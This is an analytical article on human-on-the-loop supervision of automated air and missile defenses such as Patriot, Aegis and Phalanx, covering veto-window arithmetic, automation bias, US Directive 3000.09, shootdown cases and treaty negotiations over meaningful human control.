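# Human-on-the-Loop Supervision of Fast Automated Weapons and Its Operational Record

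## What a supervisor with a veto does, and how much time there is

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a weapon selects targets and fires at them by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Militaries use it mainly for air and missile defense, where targets arrive fast and sometimes many at a time. The best-known examples are American: Aegis, the combat system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles; Patriot, the Army's mobile surface-to-air missile system; and Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends a ship at close range. Each has a setting that lets the computer fire without a separate order for each shot.

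Such settings are decades old. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how air defense crews began to lose reaction time between the world wars, when faster aircraft entered service. Supersonic aircraft and more advanced missiles later cut that time further. The problem became acute for navies after 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying anti-ship missiles. The US Navy began using Phalanx around the end of the 1970s. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that more than 45 states have a total of 2,000 close-in ship defenses of this type.

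Some people hold that a supervisor who can stop such a weapon controls it. Critics answer that a few seconds in front of a screen give the supervisor control in name only, and others consider the supervisor less reliable than the weapon. All three views depend on assumptions about what the supervisor can see and do during an engagement, and for how long.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement begins when a radar detects an object. The computer joins successive detections into a track, its record of the object's position, speed, height and label. Classification determines what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's emissions. Identification determines whose it is, partly through IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code. The system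 also compares the object's course and speed with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft that it has on file.

The next step is the decision to engage, made under the rules of engagement, the orders governing when a crew may fire. If several tracks qualify, the computer ranks them by criteria that people programmed beforehand. The launcher then fires. A person can still call off some missiles in flight, but a gun operator can only stop the burst, not recall shells already fired.

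An error at one step in this chain carries over to the next. If the computer labels a friendly jet as a missile, the operators may never ask whose aircraft it is, because they are treating it as a missile.

What separates the three arrangements is the part that a person plays at the later steps.

| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Computer, with a person watching | Computer, with a person watching | Computer |
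| Classify and identify | Computer suggests a label; a person can check or correct it | Computer assigns a label; a person can correct it while time remains | Computer |
| Decide | A person authorizes the engagement | Computer, unless a person objects | Computer |
| Fire | Only after authorization | If nobody has objected | With no chance of objection |
| Abort | A person, if the weapon allows it | A person, if the weapon allows it | Nobody in time |

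Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sort the functions that a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information (which includes detection and tracking), analyzing it (which includes classification and identification), selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. These classes are useful because a word such as "manual" describes only the last step, and a crew that fires every missile by hand may still depend on a computer for everything it believes about the target.

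Writers draw the line between "in" and "on" the loop in different places. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, uses "on the loop" in *Patriot Wars* as another term for supervisory control, in which an operator sets goals, monitors the system and intervenes when necessary. He counts a crew that must authorize each engagement as in the loop. Bode and Watts are less consistent. In one table they class a person who approves targets selected by a program as on the loop, but in another they describe the in-the-loop operator as one who must approve the release of the weapon. Authorization is the better dividing line because it determines what happens when the person does nothing.

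### Consent, veto and silence

The standard scale for this comes from outside the military debate. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were reviewing the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and they set out ten levels of automation. At level one the person does the whole job. At level ten the computer decides everything, including whether to tell the person about it. The levels that matter most for weapons lie in the middle:

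- At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- At level six, the computer selects an action, informs the person, and carries it out unless the person stops it.
- At level seven, the computer acts and informs the person afterwards.

A weapon that needs a person's consent to fire is at level five or below, and one that fires unless a person vetoes it is at level six. From level seven up, the person is out of the loop.

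Levels five and six differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, though two crews working at them might behave identically on a quiet day. Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires consent, so the system will not fire unless the operator authorizes it, while its automatic mode gives the operator a veto, so the system will fire unless the operator halts it. If the operator is looking at another screen or cannot tell what a track is, if two officers disagree, or if the radio link to headquarters has dropped, the missile stays in its launcher in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode.

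An operator who must consent to each shot therefore needs a reason to shoot, while one with a veto needs a reason to stop, and must find it soon enough and trust it enough to overrule the computer. Hesitation can be disastrous in either mode. A crew that hesitates to give consent may lose the ship to a real missile, and a crew that hesitates to use its veto will shoot down an airliner or a friendly jet. Choosing the mode means deciding which of these errors to accept when the operator does not act.

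Bode and Watts argue that the distinction between approval and veto can disappear in practice, with formal approval becoming a time-limited veto once the system runs at machine speed. This is a plausible description of the operator's thinking, since someone who has approved every recommendation all day and has seconds to decide on the next is only checking for a reason to refuse. But the default still differs, because at level five the system does not fire if the operator freezes.

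Two weapons at level six can also give their supervisors very different amounts of control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects to placing human control and automation at opposite ends of one scale, and proposes two separate scales so that a designer can aim for high levels of both. Hawley similarly criticizes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, because it has few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. A supervisor who could restrict automatic fire to one sector of sky, or to objects above a certain speed, would have more control than one who could only press a stop button, though both have a veto.

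Sheridan and Verplank's level six requires the computer to inform the person in plenty of time to stop it. That is a modest requirement for a machine arm on the seabed, but for a weapon the time available has to be calculated.

### The veto window

The veto window is the time between the moment a supervisor can see what the machine intends and the last moment at which it can be stopped. For a single approaching target, and counting only the time before launch, it is

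*W* = (*D* − *L*) / *v* − *c*

where *D* is the target's distance at first detection, *L* its distance at the last useful launch point, *v* its speed, and *c* the time that the system needs to form and classify the track. The last useful launch point is where the target will be when the interceptor has to leave if it is to arrive in time. It lies farther out than the place where the two are to meet, because the target keeps coming while the interceptor flies. If the meeting place is at distance *M* and the interceptor averages speed *u*, then

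*L* = *M* + *v* × (*M* / *u*)

In an invented example, a ship first detects a sea-skimming missile at 24.7 km, roughly the distance at which an object flying at 4 meters comes over the horizon for a radar 16 meters above the water. The crew wants to intercept the missile at least 5 km from the ship. The ship's interceptor averages 800 m/s, and the system needs 10 seconds to form and classify the track.

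The interceptor flies 5,000 meters to the meeting place at 800 m/s, which takes 6.25 seconds. A missile at 300 m/s covers 1,875 meters in that time, so the interceptor must launch by the time the missile is 6,875 meters away. The missile takes 59.4 seconds to fly the 17,825 meters to that point. Classification takes ten of those seconds, leaving about 49.

If the missile flies at 850 m/s instead, it covers 5,312 meters while the interceptor is on its way, so the last useful launch point moves out to about 10,300 meters. The missile reaches that point 16.9 seconds after detection. Classification again takes 10 seconds, which leaves about 7.

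The faster missile is not quite three times as fast as the slower one, yet the window shrinks to a seventh, because classification and the interceptor's flight take 16.25 seconds whatever the target does. The slow missile takes about 66 seconds to get from the horizon to the interception point, which leaves the crew ample time, while the fast one takes about 23. At around 1,200 m/s, no time is left, and the person would be out of the loop even if the crew still had the weapon in the same mode, with the same button at hand.

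Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them drive the result.

| Assumption | Window at 300 m/s | Window at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 49 s | 7 s |
| Classification takes 15 s | 44 s | 2 s |
| Radar at 25 m, so first detection at 28.8 km | 63 s | 12 s |
| Crew accepts an intercept at 3 km | 59 s | 12 s |
| Interceptor averages 1,000 m/s | 51 s | 8 s |

None of these changes matters much against the slow missile. Against the fast one, taking five more seconds to classify the target uses up most of the supervisor's window, while either a taller mast or a closer intercept nearly doubles the window. A faster interceptor has a limited effect because it saves time only over the last 5 km.

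The time available depends mostly on detection range, and a sea-skimming missile is the hard case because it stays below the horizon for so long. The same crew would have nearly five minutes against an aircraft at high altitude, moving at 250 m/s and visible at 80 km. Crews are therefore short of time only against certain targets, and a shootdown in which the crew had minutes needs some other explanation.

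The formula also makes several assumptions that favor the defender. It assumes that the target flies straight in at constant speed, that the radar detects it the moment it clears the horizon, and that no time is needed for a second shot if the first misses. The most important assumption is that the machine waits until the last useful moment to fire. A system that fires as soon as it has classified the track leaves its supervisor almost no time before launch, so 49 and 7 seconds are upper limits.

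If the crew can abort the interceptor in flight, they have more time to decide. In the fast case, this adds the interceptor's 6.25 seconds of flight, for a total of about 13 seconds. But a crew that wrongly aborts at the end of the flight has no time to launch another interceptor.

In those 7 seconds, the supervisor must notice the alert, compare it with whatever else is known, decide and press the control. If five missiles arrive together, the same 7 seconds must cover five decisions, or about 1.4 seconds each. Attacks like this, which aim to overwhelm a defense by numbers, are among the cases in which the US Defense Department permits supervised automatic fire. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the department's 2023 directive allows supervised autonomous weapons for the time-critical defense of installations and platforms.

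A large number of targets can leave a person little time for each one, even when no weapon is approaching. The same article describes Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets in a week. Spread evenly, that is one every 50 seconds, day and night, which is about as long as the slow missile allows. Avengers does not fire, and people validate the targets, so the arrangement requires human consent. But the author asks at what point validation by exhausted analysts becomes a fiction.

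### What monitoring does to the person

The discussion so far has assumed a supervisor who is alert when the time to veto begins and ready to judge. Research on people who oversee automated systems suggests that real supervisors may be less alert and less ready.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A supervisor with a veto accepts the output by doing nothing. According to Hawley, the bias can grow when a system performs well for so long that its operators come to believe it is always right and stop making checks they would otherwise make.

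Loss of vigilance is the decline in attention during a long watch for something rare. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. In 2004, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air defense school, described this kind of job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

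A third difficulty is resuming control after a period of passive monitoring. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial processes, noted that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be inexperienced. Such an operator will also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a system fault or his own mistake.

Only part of this applies to weapons. A supervisor with a veto is also slow to rebuild a mental picture of the situation, but does not have to steer anything, and pressing a stop button takes no fine motor skill. Hawley reports considerable evidence that operators whose tasks a machine has taken over are slower to notice an abnormal situation and take longer to act on it. That delay reduces the time left for a veto. A supervisor who needs six seconds to work out what is on the screen has 43 seconds left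 against the slow missile in the example, and less than one second against the fast one.

### Conditions for meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners call the standard such a supervisor ought to meet "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organization Article 36 introduced in 2013. The core idea is that people must have enough information, time and authority for the use of force to be their decision, but what counts as enough remains contested. The US military has an older phrase, "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody has ever clearly defined. In his experience, developers and users claim to satisfy it even when that means little more than having somebody sit at the console.

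Bode and Watts draw on the work of other organizations to divide human control into three elements. The first is technical, such as a limit on the types of target that a weapon can attack. The second is the conditions of use, such as where a commander may switch the weapon on and for how long. The third is the interaction between person and machine during a particular engagement, which includes the supervisor's veto. Bode and Watts consider this third element decisive. Others give more weight to the limits set in advance, and much of the dispute over automatic air defense stems from this disagreement.

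Bode and Watts say an operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, have sufficient understanding of the situation, and be able to scrutinize the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. They add that the operator should be able to abort, and that stringent training is necessary but won't solve every problem. For a particular crew on a particular day, these requirements and the time available for a veto can be reduced to four conditions.

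**Information.** The crew must have access to information that could show the machine is wrong. If the only evidence about a track is the computer's label, the supervisor has nothing to check the label against, and more time will not help.

The time available for a veto must be longer than the particular supervisor needs, at their current level of alertness, to notice, judge and act.

Training must teach the crew how the system can fail and what such a failure looks like on the screen. Hawley argues that operators often need deep knowledge of the system to intervene properly, contrary to the common belief that more automation calls for less expertise. He adds that the extreme situations in which their skill matters most are the hardest to reproduce in a simulator.

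The person who sees the error must have the authority to act on it. If operators have to ask headquarters before stopping an engagement, the time to intervene will run out while they are on the radio. It will also run out if they are allowed to stop it but expect punishment for letting a real missile through, because they will want more certainty than they can get in a few seconds.

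## The view that supervision with a veto is real control

Those who consider a supervised automatic weapon to be under human control argue that people have already made the important decisions by the time a target appears. A commander chooses whether to use the automatic mode, over what area, against which types of target and for how long. Supporters of this view don't usually claim that anyone can think a shot through in seven seconds. They see the veto as a further safeguard, in case something happens that the commander did not foresee.

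Suppose a ship has to pass a hostile coast. The captain puts its close-in gun in automatic mode for the two hours of the passage and restricts it to low-flying objects approaching faster than 250 m/s. The captain has then decided that the ship will fire at anything of that description. When a missile arrives an hour later, the gun carries out that decision, much as a sentry carries out a standing order. But the gun cannot notice when the order does not fit the case, as a sentry might, so the supervisor is there to do that.

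### Control before the engagement

Lena Trabucco, an international law scholar at the US Naval War College, makes the argument with an imagined case in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. An armed drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area, predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and prompts its operator to authorize a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The public then argues about whether the operator had meaningful control, which Trabucco calls the wrong question. She would also ask about the developers who built the drone, and about the planner who sent it there and authorized it to strike in remote areas.

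Her example supports her on one point in particular. The drone requested the operator's consent but would proceed if he did not answer, so he had only a veto. He could have refused in time, but somebody else had chosen that default long before the mission.

Trabucco looks for human control in three stages, which are design and development, operational planning, and the engagement itself. Choices made in the earlier stages also affect how well a supervisor can judge during the engagement. The design of a display, for example, can influence whether an operator uses the veto. An operator who reads that a target is 95 percent likely to be an enemy may respond differently from one who reads that there is a one-in-twenty chance of killing civilians, though the figures are equivalent.

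She also rejects the British organization Article 36's demand that a person take a positive action to start each attack. She says this would certainly count as control but would give up the speed that makes such weapons useful. Yet she doubts that supervision alone would amount to meaningful control, and she declines to say that the three stages together are enough. Her article supports the claim that control begins early more strongly than the claim that a veto completes it.

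Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, gave an older statement of the view in a 2015 primer on meaningful human control. They proposed that people should make informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon, and should know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. Designers and testers should also make sure the weapon is controllable, and its operators should be properly trained. A commander could meet all of these conditions without approving each target. Scharre had earlier led the Defense Department group that drafted the 2012 US policy on autonomous weapons, and he explained its revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

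In *The End of the Loop*, the Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) goes further and wants the department to stop classifying systems by a person's place in a loop. He points out that a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. He also objects that the term sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement and draws attention away from earlier decisions. He would judge human control throughout a system's development and use, which he believes the department already does in a disjointed way. His criticism of the vocabulary is fair, but requiring a person's consent still differs from giving that person a veto.

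### Directive 3000.09

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the US Department of Defense's rule for these weapons. Its central requirement is that designers allow both commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Because the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, a decision made before the engagement can count towards it.

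The department attaches more specific conditions to the phrase. Testing must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.

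The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Weapons whose operators have a veto also count, and the department calls them "operator-supervised". The department requires that these operators be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it does not specify a time in seconds or an acceptable level of damage. Sheridan and Verplank's level six was stricter because it required plenty of time to intervene.

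A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class of targets. By the department's definition, the gun in the example is an autonomous weapon, because the gun selects the targets and the captain does not. The official American position is therefore that people can exercise enough judgment over the use of force without choosing each target, not that setting the mode amounts to choosing each one.

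Most new autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The department exempts four groups from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel (equipment rather than people) for local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks, when they protect installations with personnel or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard;
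- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel.

Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx fit the second description when they defend a ship or base against missiles. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment, and officials must document why the exemption applies. For weapons that need senior review, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

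The department also accepts that some mistakes will happen. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

The Department of Defense already had an exemption for local defense in 2012. It allowed supervised weapons to stop time-critical or saturation attacks on manned installations and platforms, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets." The 2023 directive refers to materiel targets instead, and it also covers networked defenses, in which the weapon may be located away from the installation it protects. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the definition of an autonomous weapon no longer includes the word "human" before "operator," but the directive still defines an operator as a person.

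A more important change was the exemption for defending unmanned vehicles. The drone-warfare analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made armed ground robots easier to develop. Unlike the exemption for crewed platforms, the new exemption doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. Unmanned vehicles also have no crew to save, so the usual reasons for letting a weapon fire by itself are weaker than they are for a warship.

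### Whether the directive changed in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on September 3. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

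On September 16, nearly two weeks after the deadline, Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the department's policy. The 2023 text appears to have still been the latest public version at the start of December. The department could have revised the policy without publishing the result, as it did that year with the military's targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says officials approved the revised doctrine in April without announcing it. The new doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring." A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

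That doctrine concerns the choice of targets generally, and it does not change the exemption for air defense. But if commanders exercise control mainly through rules made in advance, it matters how easily the makers of those rules can change them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that US forces field them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A policy change could put those weapons in automatic use without changing the hardware.

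### The argument from necessity

The practical case for automatic fire is that a crew facing many missiles cannot approve every shot in time. Suppose five of the fast missiles from the earlier example arrive together, the ship has about 7 seconds before it must launch, and the operator needs 3 seconds to judge each missile. In semi-automatic mode, he can authorize only two launches, leaving three missiles unengaged, while in automatic mode the ship can engage all five if its launchers are quick enough.

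Senior officials have made the same argument more generally. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, who told a Senate committee in 2020 that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. People would still make the decisions that ethics and morality required them to make, and machines would do the rest at what he called "the speed of relevance." In 2024 Craig Martell, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought it was possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

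The same arithmetic limits the veto. The operator with time to authorize two launches also has time to examine only two of the five automatic ones, so the other three go ahead unchecked. He could stop all five at once, but that would leave the ship undefended against whichever missiles are real. In a saturation attack, most of the protection against a wrong shot has to come from the settings.

Necessity also justifies automatic fire only while time is short. A crew with nearly five minutes to consider a high-flying aircraft can give or refuse consent. The commander may have left the automatic mode on because missiles might also come, but that does not make automatic fire at the aircraft necessary. A system that fires automatically at fast, low objects and requires consent before firing at anything else would meet the same need at less risk, provided that it classifies the objects correctly.

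### The argument from restriction

Defenders of the view add that these weapons have the narrow job of protecting a ship, a base or a group of troops by firing at incoming objects. A missile or an attack drone has nobody aboard, so the system rarely has to distinguish a soldier from a civilian, the task that most worries critics of autonomous weapons. Trabucco similarly considers uninhabited land, such as deserts, and most of the sea less risky for civilians than a city.

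Phalanx fits this description well because it shoots only at close range. Patriot fits it less well because its missiles can reach aircraft tens of kilometers away, where friendly jets and civilian traffic may be flying. Networked defense is even harder to describe as covering a small area, because the weapon may be far from what it protects.

Limiting a weapon to materiel targets also does not keep people safe by itself. An aircraft is materiel, but it may carry a crew and hundreds of passengers. The limit rules out targeting people as such, but the system can still classify a crewed aircraft as a missile and treat it as the kind of target the commander approved. How much the limit protects people therefore depends on classification, the step a hurried supervisor is least able to check.

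### Settling oversight before fielding

If the settings and the display determine how much a supervisor can do, one remedy is to inspect them before the weapon enters service. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that Congress require AI systems to pass such an inspection before the military awards a contract. Developers would have to demonstrate, among other things, that a system is robust and explainable and that people can oversee it. They would document the tests, the system's known failure modes, representative training data and suitable uses. The group argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

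The group does not itself believe a veto gives real control. It thinks on-the-loop supervision collapses under realistic conditions, and it also wants the law to give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive this minimum, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. In the example, one fast missile leaves the crew more than five seconds, but five missiles together leave far less time for each. Without the exemption, the law would forbid automatic fire in the situation where militaries most want it, but the exemption means the law would not help the supervisors who have the least time.

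Directive 3000.09 already provides for something like certification. Before a weapon is fielded, senior reviewers must verify that its controls, training and doctrine have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment, and that monitoring is in place to detect changes in its surroundings, data and use. However, supervised defenses of ships and bases are exempt from that review, so their fitness is checked through ordinary testing and acquisition procedures. The exemption may be reasonable for a gun with decades of service, but it is harder to defend for a new system that qualifies only because it does the same job.

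Outsiders also have difficulty checking how well the procedures work. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined in 2023 to tell reporters which weapons had undergone senior review. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Those principles are a related set of guidelines from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The survey shows that officials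 can endorse limits in advance without ensuring that anyone will check them later, but it cannot show that the settings on Patriot or Phalanx are unsound, because the sample was small, some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

### What defenders of the view must show

The case for real control depends on two factual claims, one of which is that the limits set in advance fit the conditions crews meet. A commander who approves automatic fire against missiles has made a judgment about missiles, but not about a friendly jet that matches the stored description of a missile. If the gun fires at that jet, it is not carrying out his decision. Defenders therefore need evidence that such mismatches are rare, or that commanders learn of them quickly enough to change the settings. Patriot's interceptions of Iraqi missiles in 2003 are evidence that the defense was useful, but not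 that its settings kept aircraft safe.

The other claim is that supervisors do stop errors when the settings fail. This is hard to document because a prevented error may never lead to an inquiry, while a shootdown produces a detailed report. Public records will therefore make the veto look worse than it is. Even so, a crew's restraint is evidence for the veto only if the weapon would have fired without their intervention. A weapon in semi-automatic mode does not fire without consent, so a crew that withholds it may show excellent judgment but does not show that a person can stop an automatic weapon.

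## The view that the veto is control in name only

Critics of supervised automatic fire accept that a person at the console can stop the weapon, but argue that being able to stop it is not the same as deciding to fire. The supervisor sees a label that the computer chose, has seconds to question it, and has spent the previous hours watching the computer get things right. He may let the shot go ahead because he found no reason to object, without having judged that the target is hostile.

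Human Rights Watch made an early version of this argument in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report it wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report divided weapons into those with humans in, on and out of the loop, but it counted on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous if their supervision was so limited that they were effectively out of the loop. Under this approach, a weapon's classification depends on how much its supervisor can do in practice.

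The same weapon can therefore change category during a single watch. The supervisor on the ship in the earlier example has 49 seconds against one slow missile but about 1.4 seconds for each of five fast ones, with the same mode and button. A ban on nominal supervision would have to cover certain uses of a weapon as well as certain designs. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks for a prohibition on systems that "inherently lack" meaningful human control. That wording would probably not cover Patriot, because its crews have minutes to consider some targets.

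### Air defense as a precedent

Bode and Watts looked for evidence in weapons already in service. They reviewed existing databases of autonomous weapons, then compiled a catalogue of 28 air defense systems from around the world, describing the automated and autonomous features of each. They also studied in detail four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Three had destroyed airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. The fourth, Patriot, had shot down friendly jets.

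Bode and Watts found that as militaries gave more tasks to computers, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, a role they call "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator's only task may be to stop a wrong engagement, but he needs a thorough understanding of the system and the situation to do it well. They argue that the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on operators together prevent any real deliberation, and that operators have been unintentionally "set up to fail". These pressures make one another worse, since operators need more time to question a complex system but have less time when it is fast.

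At least 89 militaries use air defense systems. Each transfer of a task to the computer may have seemed modest, but Bode and Watts argue more broadly that decades of such transfers produced an unspoken norm among militaries that a small role for the operator is appropriate. They worry that this norm will undercut any treaty on human control, because negotiators may take existing air defenses as proof that light supervision is acceptable.

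The American exemption for local defense in Directive 3000.09 fits this account, though it is a published rule rather than an unstated practice. But automatic air defense may have spread because governments considered shooting at missiles an unusual job and accepted light supervision for it, without lowering their standard for anything else. To show that the norm has spread, Bode and Watts would need cases in which a military cited air defense to justify light supervision of another kind of weapon.

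The study also provides better evidence of how these systems work than of how often supervision fails. A catalogue of features shows what a weapon can do but not how crews use it, and the study calls for militaries to open their operating practices to scrutiny. It cannot provide a failure rate because its four systems were chosen for having hit the wrong aircraft. In the three airliner cases, crews fired by hand, so those cases show how much operators depend on their displays, not whether a veto works.

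### Patriot and the middle ground

Hawley came to a similar position from inside the Army, and he writes that he is less optimistic about automated weapons than he once was. He draws a hard lesson from Patriot, that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Such a crew can't recognize when to use its veto.

Hawley adds that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, so he is not simply calling for more training. He judges that humans are very poor at staying vigilant and keeping track of the situation, which are the job's main demands. Automation can also increase the workload, because a more complex system has more components for operators to monitor. He concludes that it is, in many respects, unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

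Hawley places current systems in what the design researcher Donald Norman called the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. They can't handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably enough to be left alone, but they work well enough most of the time that the people watching them lose the readiness to step in. He regards mistakes like the Patriot shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a system's own characteristics make inevitable.

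A more accurate machine could end up firing more wrong shots. The number of wrong shots depends on how often the machine errs and what share of its errors the supervisor catches, and that share may fall as errors become rarer.

| Machine errors per 1,000 engagements | Share the supervisor catches | Wrong shots per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 5 | 40% | 3 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

In this example, halving the machine's errors increases the number of wrong shots because the supervisor gets worse faster than the machine improves. But a machine that errs only once is safer than the other two even if the supervisor catches nothing. Intermediate reliability is therefore dangerous only if supervisors deteriorate quickly enough as the machine improves, and Hawley gives no rates that would show whether Patriot's did. The weapon is safest in the last row, where the veto is worthless, so a person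 could agree with the critics about the veto and still favor automatic fire.

Hawley himself accepts automatic fire against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, for the same reason as its defenders. He also warns against operators who are "too closely on-the-loop", meaning that they distrust the system and won't give it the freedom the attack requires. He objects to where the Army used the automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that its control logic came from Safeguard, an American missile defense of the 1970s built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes about what a track is, or whose it is, are more likely.

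He asks for three things before anyone uses such a system: users who accept that it can be wrong and learn from experience when to trust it, crews trained on difficult cases instead of rote drills, and a development process that allows redesign after testing. These are conditions for prudent use, so he agrees with the treaty campaigners less than his harsher sentences suggest.

### Who takes the blame

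The critics also argue that it is unfair to hold a supervisor responsible for what a weapon did if he could not really direct it, and that investigators are nonetheless most likely to blame him. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure he had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

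A veto makes this kind of blame easy to assign. Investigators can always ask why the supervisor didn't press the button, and not pressing it will look like negligence to people who know how the engagement ended. After a Patriot shot down a US Navy jet in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer directing the engagement because he had not called it off. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted. He thought hindsight had misled the board, and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

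Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, says in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. According to a UN transcript, one delegation at the treaty talks made the related point that states needed to keep the concept of human control in the text to determine who would be legally responsible for a war crime. If a weapon has no supervisor, it may be unclear who should answer for an unlawful attack. A nominal supervisor creates a different danger, because somebody will be held responsible but it may be the wrong person.

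The argument explains why nominal control would matter, but whether a particular supervisor's control was nominal depends on what he could see and how long he had to act. If the evidence was on his screen and he had time to act on it, blaming him may be fair. If he had neither, a military could assign responsibility to the commander who chose the mode or the officials who approved the design. That would remove the unfairness to the supervisor, but it wouldn't give him any more control.

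### What a treaty would ask of the supervisor

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of arms. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts held 30 days of formal meetings to draft the elements of a possible new instrument.

In July 2024 the draft counted a weapon as autonomous even if it had a human operator, provided that it needed "only nominal human input after activation". This was close to the Human Rights Watch position of 2012. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported the sentence as a way to close loopholes. But it no longer appeared in the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which asked instead for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under that version, states should, among other things:

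- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself;
- make sure that the weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner" and/or has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- give personnel understandable interfaces, and train them in the system's capabilities and limitations;
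- reduce automation bias as much as possible.

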